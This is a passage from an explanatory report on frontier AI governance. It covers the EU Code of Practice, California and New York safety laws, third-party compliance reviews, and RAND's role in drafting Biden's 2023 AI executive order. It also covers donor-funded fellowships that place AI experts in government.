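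Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies.

The Act's duties for new models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission said that during that year it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. To punish a company for ignoring its own framework, it would have to show that this also breached one of the Act's duties.

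### What the American states require

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The drawback is that developers can reduce their exposure to penalties by promising less, which gives them a reason to keep phrases such as "may consider" in their frameworks.

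New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law makes developers hire an outside auditor. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits to check that companies keep their promises. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent certification of AI, backed the idea.

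SB 53 has the best-documented link to expert advice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside verification. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said he drew on the report for SB 53, and most of these ideas are in the law. But advocacy groups, including Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, and Wiener introduced it before the final report appeared.

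A separate paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. It said the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. The state laws partly fit this view, because most of their requirements are for information.

### Checking whether companies keep their promises

A safety framework is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether its staff follow it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out how an independent reviewer could check. The paper focuses on voluntary reviews, but much of its analysis would also apply to audits required by law. Aidan Homewood and several co-authors work at GovAI.

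A compliance review checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Judging whether the framework would keep the public safe requires an adequacy review.

No existing type of firm is ideal for the job. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to check compliance and handle secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the opposite strengths and few staff to spare. Law firms are good at interviewing employees, and in many places they can keep their findings legally privileged, but privilege helps the company more than the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, although it may then be unclear which one is responsible for a mistake.

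The reviewer then needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- structural: organisation charts, board minutes and public statements
- procedural: internal reports, process documents and approval emails
- operational: staff interviews, meetings and observation of people at work
- technical: test results, system logs and access to the models

Board minutes may show that the company has a rule, while interviews and logs can show whether anyone follows it. The more revealing sources are also the most sensitive, and at a company that followed RAND's advice for SL4, a reviewer would not have access to the weights.

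Vague promises have to become something a reviewer can check. For example, a framework might say that the company will keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough to release) accurate after the release. One method is to break this promise into specific controls, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records whether each is in place. This gives clearer answers than grading the original promise, but a company could carry out every control and still have an inaccurate safety case.

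Homewood and colleagues offer three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four and evaluation firm | Big Four and specialists |
| Evidence | Structural only | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | A few controls | A full set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
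| If the company fails | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist package, the public would learn almost nothing. A company could fail the review, truthfully announce that it had taken place, and still release its model on schedule.

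Homewood and colleagues do not say how much a review would cost. The costs include the reviewer's fees, which rise with the time spent, and the working hours of the company's managers, lawyers and other staff. Some of these costs are the same whatever the scope of the review, so they burden small companies most. A company could save some time by doing an internal review first and naming a single contact person.

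Outside review also creates security risks. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation, and a reviewer who wants to be hired again has reason to be lenient. That risk is higher if the reviewer also sells the company other services, such as testing its models.

By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews. Industry in general has been more guarded. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but says they do not replace internal processes. Homewood, Anderljung and their colleague Noemi Dreksler have since contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of how to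 audit companies' safety and security.

### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

A company can also lower its safeguards and still comply with its framework, if the framework permits it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with frameworks considered how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. The six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

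Some companies had broadened these provisions over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. It promised to announce any such change, to stay more protective than the other developer, and to loosen its restrictions only if this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed its broadest wording in September 2025.

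The companies reason that if an attacker can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a second model with the same abilities protect few people. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can rarely be sure what a rival's model can do or how well it is safeguarded. Anthropic was unsure whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's model. Rivals may also keep some of their safeguards secret.

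Even with perfect information, the total risk could rise. Harmful medical advice affects more people as more people use models that give it, and an attacker may combine two models with different strengths. Small increases by individual companies also compound. If ten successive releases each posed 5 per cent more risk than the one before, the last would pose 63 per cent more than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

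OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process if the company kept it, but outsiders would need something like a compliance review to know whether it had. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code seems to let companies compare themselves with openly available models when they decide how well to guard their weights. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against harmful use.

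### How much of this came from GovAI?

GovAI's strongest claim to influence is Anderljung's official role as a vice-chair, because vice-chairs help to write the Code, while an institute can only recommend wording. But he served as an independent expert, not as GovAI's representative, and the published drafts do not show who wrote which clause. He also co-wrote the brief that described the Code as unclear on competitors' models, so his role did not guarantee a clear answer on a question GovAI considered important.

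Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair in the group on risk assessment, co-wrote the paper on compliance reviews, which states that she did so in a personal capacity. The paper cites the third draft of the Code, which already recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks, so the paper can't have been the source of that recommendation.

Matching language is weaker evidence of influence. The 2023 paper introduced the term "frontier" for highly capable models with potentially dangerous abilities, according to co-authors writing in Lawfare, and both California and New York use the word in their laws. However, four leading AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the paper, so legislators could easily have picked up the term from industry. The paper's four proposed standards also resemble the Code's main duties, but much of that content was already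 in the Act.

There is no testimony from officials that GovAI influenced the rules. GovAI reports that it gave AI companies feedback on their frameworks in 2025, but it doesn't name the companies or any changes they made. SB 53's author has given public testimony, but it credits the California experts.

The main rival explanation is that the companies developed the approach that lawmakers adopted. Anthropic published its first framework two months after the 2023 paper, and in May 2024 leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. Staff from some of these companies had co-written the paper, so ideas may have passed both ways between industry and GovAI. The EU Act and the California and New York laws mostly require what leading companies had already said they would do, and none of them includes the paper's most distinctive option, a government licence to develop or deploy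 frontier models.

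## RAND's part in the 2023 executive order and the dispute over its funding

RAND helped to draft Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. In the same year RAND accepted $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, and critics concluded that a wealthy donor had bought influence over federal policy. President Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months, but the argument about RAND's funding has continued.

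### What the order required

The order covered many subjects, including discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The dispute about RAND mostly concerns section 4, on safety and security. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises federal documents, the Commerce Department had 90 days to make developers of the largest models report on their training, who owned the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. Section 4 also started work on identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

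An executive order can bind companies only under a power that Congress has already granted. Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, called this a significant overreach because earlier presidents had used the Act for specific production and supply-chain crises. The objection has some force, since a report about a training run produces no goods, but the Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and the reporting duty required nothing more.

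### What RAND did

Work on the order began well before RAND's part in it became public. In June 2023 officials said they were laying the groundwork for executive orders on AI, according to press reports collected by the American Presidency Project. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had warned the Senate that March about AI and the design of advanced biological weapons (Matheny 2023).

Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later told Politico that this help consisted of initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relays both statements in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

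In December 2023, Politico cited unnamed sources who described a larger role for RAND. In Cruz's retelling of the report, a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4. The two versions may describe the same documents, since an adviser could call several pages of proposed clauses "recommendations". Confirming this would require the drafts, none of which is public.

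Cruz therefore asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for a list of RAND's federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) records that he requested a list of meetings as well. Full answers would settle most of the factual dispute.

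The best public evidence of what RAND wanted is the testimony that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the order. That testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), made six recommendations. The Federal Register text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) does not support Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six".

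| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large jobs on them | Required reports on clusters; planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Used the same figure, but only made developers report their security measures | Partial |
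| Have independent assessors review frontier models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results; gave nobody the power to stop a release | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour | No |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check their customers | Started a screening framework tied to federal research money | Partial |
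| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Relied on the same framework | Partial |

Biden's order addressed five of the six subjects but adopted none of the recommendations in full. It differed most from the third recommendation. Alstott compared his proposed review to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and suggested that developers might have to hold back a model until they had fixed its problems. The order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

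Even the close matches do not show who influenced whom. Officials had been working on the order for at least three months when Alstott testified, so he may have been repeating advice RAND had already given them, or describing ideas he knew they favoured. He and Matheny had both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and probably shared many views with the people drafting the order. The compute figure had also appeared in July in the paper that GovAI's Markus Anderljung co-wrote, and leading developers had promised the White House that month to test their models and share safety information.

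RAND clearly took part in drafting the order, and according to Politico it shaped section 4 more than RAND's spokesperson suggested. There is much weaker evidence that Biden would not have signed such an order without RAND.

### The grants to RAND, CSET and GovAI

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, publishes the grants. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a $5.5 million gift to RAND in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which copies the funder's grants data, list two of the later gifts.

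| Date | Amount | What RAND was to spend it on |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two projects, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center, now part of CAST |
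| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, the testing project that RAND runs with METR |

These gifts add up to $37 million. The true total is higher because the table leaves out the amount Open Philanthropy gave RAND in July 2024.

Press reports give different totals mainly because they count different gifts. The $10.5 million figure covers only the October 2023 gift, while Cruz's $16 million also includes the one from April. The October gift probably paid for little or none of the work on the order, since it arrived in the month Biden signed it. The April gift is more likely to have paid for some of that work, because it supported a fund to produce information for policymakers. But no public document connects either gift to the drafting.

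The two gifts RAND received in 2023, worth $16 million in total, were more important than their size suggests because Matheny could spend them at his own discretion. A government contract usually pays for an answer to the client's question, whereas even a small discretionary sum can start a programme that no agency has asked for. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* put RAND's 2023 revenue at more than $350 million, so the gifts came to less than 5 per cent of a year's income.

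CSET depended far more heavily on the same donor. Granted AI, a grants database, reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of its first grant to CSET, which provided $55 million over five years to launch the centre. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time. That total would include about $42 million in later grants. CSET reports total funding of more than $100 million over five years, which may include money from other donors.

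In its annual report, GovAI names its main institutional funders and says it completed its first audit in 2025, but it doesn't say how much each funder gave. A reader who wants to know what share of that year's spending Coefficient Giving paid for has to look for the amounts in the donor's records. RAND links to a list of funders from CAST's web page.

### Links to AI companies

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and that year he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit personally from the shares, but the charity now has the conflict, because unless it sells them it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

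In September 2023 Anthropic listed Matheny as one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. He therefore held the position while RAND was advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic. Cruz's letter calls him a current member, but Anthropic has said that he left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Cruz also points to Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. She and Helen Toner of CSET, who left OpenAI's board at the same time, are now on GovAI's board. Neither seems likely to defend OpenAI's interests, since both voted to remove its chief executive shortly before they left. But their positions show how few people hold the senior posts in this field.

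Cruz exaggerates when he calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". OpenAI and Anthropic do not own it, and its money comes mainly from Facebook shares. A large investment in one AI company is still a serious conflict of interest.

### The case against the arrangement

A donor can influence policy by funding people who already agree with it, giving them staff, time and access to officials that people with other views lack. The critics therefore do not need to show that anyone at Open Philanthropy told RAND what to write. The Washington Examiner accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that their money still makes their preferences more prominent in policy debates.

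The grant records support this criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, investigated CSET's launch grant and recommended the October 2023 gift to RAND. Matheny led CSET as its founding director when it received the first grant, and RAND as its president when it received the second. Open Philanthropy says in the records that it was impressed with his earlier work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. Funding people with good records is sensible, but here it meant that one grantmaker's judgement of Matheny affected two of Washington's main sources of advice on AI.

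An official who consults several experts may think they agree independently when they share a funder. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists three witnesses on the day Alstott testified: Gregory Allen of CSIS, Alstott, and Dewey Murdick, then head of CSET. At least two of them worked for organisations with large grants from Open Philanthropy.

Critics also say that concern about future catastrophes draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Open Philanthropy also paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Fortune (2023) quotes a Politico article saying critics feared this network would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". All six of Alstott's recommendations concern security or catastrophic misuse rather than biased hiring software or wrongful arrests.

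The order as a whole did cover such harms. Fortune (2025) describes Biden-era efforts to limit government use of AI tools that discriminate by race, gender or disability, including facial recognition that had led to wrongful arrests of Black men. RAND's priorities therefore did not keep the others out of the order. They may have kept others off the agenda in Congress, which has time for only a few bills, but that would be hard to show.

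Cruz makes almost the opposite complaint, that the order regulated too much and protected established AI companies by discouraging competitors. This criticism fits the order poorly, because the reporting duties applied only to developers of the very largest models, and start-ups with less computing power had nothing to report. It would apply better to a review like the one Alstott proposed, with the power to hold back a release, but the White House did not adopt that proposal.

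Much of the letter, which Cruz sent less than two months before a presidential election, is about censorship. He points out that the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND contracts for research on misinformation in 2021 and 2022, and that an April 2024 RAND paper proposed requirements for basic content moderation. But he does not cite a clause of the order that limits speech. His argument about who pays for policy advice is stronger and does not depend on the one about censorship.

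### RAND's safeguards

RAND says that it reviews all research publications, screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains staff to avoid them, and discloses who paid for published research. These are serious safeguards for a report, but according to the note describing them in Alstott's testimony, the testimony "is not a research publication" and the opinions are his alone. RAND's review process therefore did not have to cover the six recommendations, and it probably did not cover draft clauses sent privately to the White House either. The testimony also does not name any donors.

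According to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, Matheny also had critics inside RAND, who accused its leaders of pushing an agenda from effective altruism. Many people in that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, worry about advanced AI.

A better reply is that RAND has published findings that weakened the case for alarm about AI. Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, Mouton and colleagues at RAND reported that the language models they tested gave no measurable help with planning a biological attack beyond what the internet provided. Both claims can be true, because a model can help with a task without being better than the internet. But the study made the danger look much less urgent than the testimony did, and RAND published it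 soon after accepting $16 million from a donor worried about such dangers.

Ben Buchanan, who moved from CSET to Biden's White House, told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only superiors were the president and top White House officials. His reply addresses the charge that a donor gave him instructions, but not the argument that donors gain influence by choosing whom to support.

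### Industry influence

Defenders of philanthropic funding also point out that companies spend far more on influencing policy. Meta alone reported spending about $19 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2023, more than Open Philanthropy gave RAND that year for training, research and a graduate school. If donors stopped paying for outside expertise, officials would probably rely more on the companies.

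Investors have used some of the same methods as think tanks. The Daily Herald describes a group led by Jacob Helberg that began as an informal supper club and later received money from Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. The group helped draft the law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and Helberg then began preparing an executive order.

Industry lobbying can also help delay an order. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models. He postponed it while company executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played a key role in lobbying against the order.

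The other side's larger budgets do not make RAND's advice independent, however. A senator who meets a Meta lobbyist knows whose interests the lobbyist represents and can discount the advice accordingly. RAND's advice carries more weight because people expect it to be neutral, so an undisclosed conflict of interest could mislead them more.

### Do funders change the findings?

Medicine has better evidence on this question than AI policy does, because researchers can compare many trials of similar products. Andreas Lundh and colleagues did so in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results than other studies, and 34 per cent more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Standard checks for bias in trial design did not explain the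 difference.

The comparison between drug trials and think tanks is imperfect. Unlike a drug company testing its own product, Open Philanthropy had no product that the order would promote, although its main donor owned part of Anthropic. But a medical trial follows a protocol and measures an outcome, while the writer of a policy memo has much more freedom to choose which dangers to discuss and which remedies to leave out. Colleagues who review the memo can catch a wrong number, but they are less likely to notice a question that went unasked because nobody would fund it.

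RAND could have addressed some of these concerns by naming its AI donors in Alstott's testimony and, once Biden had signed the order, publishing the text it sent to the White House, leaving out anything classified. Readers could then have checked Politico's account for themselves. Funding from several donors with different views would do more to protect independence, but few donors pay for research on frontier AI.

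### How much of the order took effect

Federal agencies carried out many of the order's tasks. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require reports from developers of the most powerful systems. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that no released model had crossed the order's main compute threshold by the end of 2024, so early reports probably concerned planned training runs more than finished models. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized it.

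Other work under the order produced research and advice. Commerce formed a consortium of 200 organisations to advise on many of the order's priorities, according to GZERO Media's *Biden preaches AI safety*. BGR Group's *BGR AI Brief* (2024) reports that NIST signed a two-year agreement with a biology research group to develop screening tools for synthetic DNA. The NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict models with openly published weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and keep open the option of restricting models later. If donors worried about AI had captured the process, as alleged, it could easily have produced a stricter answer.

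Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after he returned to office. This ended the reporting duty, which had depended on the order. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for an AI action plan within 180 days. Parts of the original order survived in other forms. California copied its definition of a large model, Trump's action plan kept the idea of screening DNA orders, and the Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute under a new name.

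Then Trump brought back part of what he had revoked. Fortune (2026) reported in May that national security concerns were pushing his administration towards oversight it had once rejected. According to CIO Dive, the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the White House's view of the government's role in evaluating AI. After the delay in May, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and asks developers to give the government access to the most capable models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

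The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. An administration that had rejected Biden's approach adopted some of the same measures once a model's abilities alarmed it. This makes it less likely that the 2023 order existed only because a donor paid for the advice. But under the new order developers can refuse to give access, whereas Biden's order required the largest developers to report.

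## Fellowships, secondments and moves into government

Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before RAND advised it on the 2023 executive order, so they knew the offices they were advising. Research organisations now deliberately train people like them and place them in government. GovAI counts this training as part of its mission, alongside producing analysis. An expert on an official's staff can see drafts that an outside researcher may never hear about, and can comment on them the same afternoon. But somebody has to choose and pay these experts, which raises much the same questions as RAND's grants.

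### How each route works

| Route | Usual length | Who pays | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowship | 3 months | GovAI | The fellow, with a supervisor's advice |
| GovAI Research Scholar post | 1 year | GovAI | The scholar, with a supervisor's advice |
| Horizon Fellowship | 1 to 2 years | Horizon, a US nonprofit | The host office |
| Secondment | Varies | Often the home employer, which the host may reimburse | The host |
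| Assignment under the US Personnel Act | Up to 2 years, with possible extensions | The home institution, the agency or both | The agency |

GovAI's seasonal fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and about ten on their own project. They also attend seminars and meet people who might later hire them. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000 for the three months. Some of GovAI's Research Scholars spend part of their year in government, whereas the fellowship does not place anyone there. Research Scholars typically earn £75,000 to £95,000 in London and $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar*.

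The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows directly in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Applicants choose among the three and need no policy experience. In its call for 2027, Horizon (2026) limits junior fellows to think tanks and adds a senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, who may advise senior decision-makers. Horizon pays fellows $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is adding 35 in 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*.

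Seconded employees keep their original jobs. Under one scheme for bringing experts into the UK government, their employer keeps paying their salary and the government reimburses up to £85,000. GovAI has seconded staff, part-time or full-time, to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and to the OECD, where two of them supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI does not say who paid them or how many went to DSIT. DSIT also recruits experts itself, and offers 12-month part-time secondments in its policy teams from autumn 2026.

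The American equivalent is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, other governments and some nonprofits. The agency and the home institution agree on how to share the cost.

### What GovAI's figures count

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* gives 9,700 for that year and only 670 for 2023.

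The 2025 report gives two totals of participants. The director's note gives 74 in the "full-time" programme, while the chapter on talent gives 81 Seasonal Fellows in two London cohorts and one in Washington. The chapter gives this as a 125 per cent increase on the previous year's 36 fellows, so 81 is the full count. The seven missing from the director's figure may have been part-time, since GovAI sometimes lets people with jobs in Washington do the fellowship that way, but GovAI does not confirm this. With either total, fewer than one application in 200 succeeded.

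About 60 per cent of GovAI alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were studying, had temporary posts or worked in other fields. The 60 per cent includes people working at companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and GovAI does not say what share went into government. The figure is of little use for judging the 2025 cohort, because most of those fellows had finished less than a year before the report came out. That cohort was much larger than the earlier ones, which had 36 people in 2024 and about 24 in 2023.

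In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent. In the latest survey, the estimated gain in impact was around 40 per cent, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. These answers are weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because respondents can't observe the career they would have had without it.

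### Careers between institutes, governments and companies

Matheny, who had founded CSET, left it for the White House in March 2021. He oversaw policy on technology and national security there until June 2022, then became RAND's president. While at the White House, he recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. He used the Personnel Act to do so, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly.

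Buchanan helped write the administration's AI policies, including the limits on chip exports to China. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of those limits. Saif Khan also went from CSET to the National Security Council, so CSET supplied at least three White House officials within a few years of opening in 2019. This strengthens the case that CSET influenced the export controls. But the October 2022 rules were much stricter on finished chips than Khan's CSET brief had been, so these officials did not simply carry out CSET's plan.

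Alstott moved from the White House to RAND, where he worked on how to regulate advanced AI. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later explained that it was not yet final. Former officials often know whom to send such proposals to, and outsiders may never hear of them.

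In Britain, Markus Anderljung was seconded from GovAI to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. He later helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice and now directs GovAI's policy and research. Jade Leung helped to set up GovAI and then worked on governance at OpenAI. By November 2025 she was the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. GovAI also seconded staff to the institute in 2024 and published papers with it on safety cases. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-wrote GovAI's paper on infrastructure for AI agents, was working on international policy at Anthropic by November 2025.

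Some people move into government from AI companies. One Horizon fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers.

### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

A Politico investigation of October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

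As with RAND's grants, critics objected to the focus on distant catastrophes and to the main donor's investment in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

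Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview with him, describes fellows and hosts deciding the work together. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also welcomed ideological diversity in that document, and Horizon's page no longer has the quoted phrase. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

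There is good evidence that the fellows had access to lawmakers, but much less evidence that they changed a bill. Photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and science. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on licensing, and Congress has not passed a licensing law.

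Lazzaro (2023) went further in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly". Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, but the money behind them was harder to see.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint to federal agencies about experts hired under the Personnel Act, and the Washington Examiner's documents on Buchanan provided a specific example of it. Buchanan defended his conduct to the newspaper and said that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

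Horizon paid its fellows with donated money while they worked for Congress, whereas taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary through the monthly reimbursements. Open Philanthropy's influence on Buchanan's appointment was therefore indirect. It had funded the institute where he built his reputation, and the institute's founder later recruited him.

### The ethics rules

Federal law treats people on Personnel Act assignments as government employees for the main conflict-of-interest rules. Officials may not work on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. Buchanan, for example, could not have worked on a federal grant to Georgetown. Chip controls had no obvious direct effect on the university's finances, and the law does not cover the interests of an employer's donors.

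Politico reported that the same Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. That seems to be a mistake, because the Act covers federal agencies and a few bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators and representatives. Those offices follow their own chamber's rules. Outsiders who work full-time in the Senate for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. House guidance accepts outside-funded fellows if the placement mainly educates the fellow and gives no special interest an undue advantage, though what counts as undue is a matter of judgement.

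Stretton's proposal is stricter than these rules and would defeat the purpose of many placements, since an office that asks for an AI expert wants help with AI. Disclosure would interfere with placements much less. A fellow's public biography could name the nonprofit that pays the salary and the nonprofit's largest donors, so that anyone dealing with the office could take this funding into account.

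### Do people matter more than reports?

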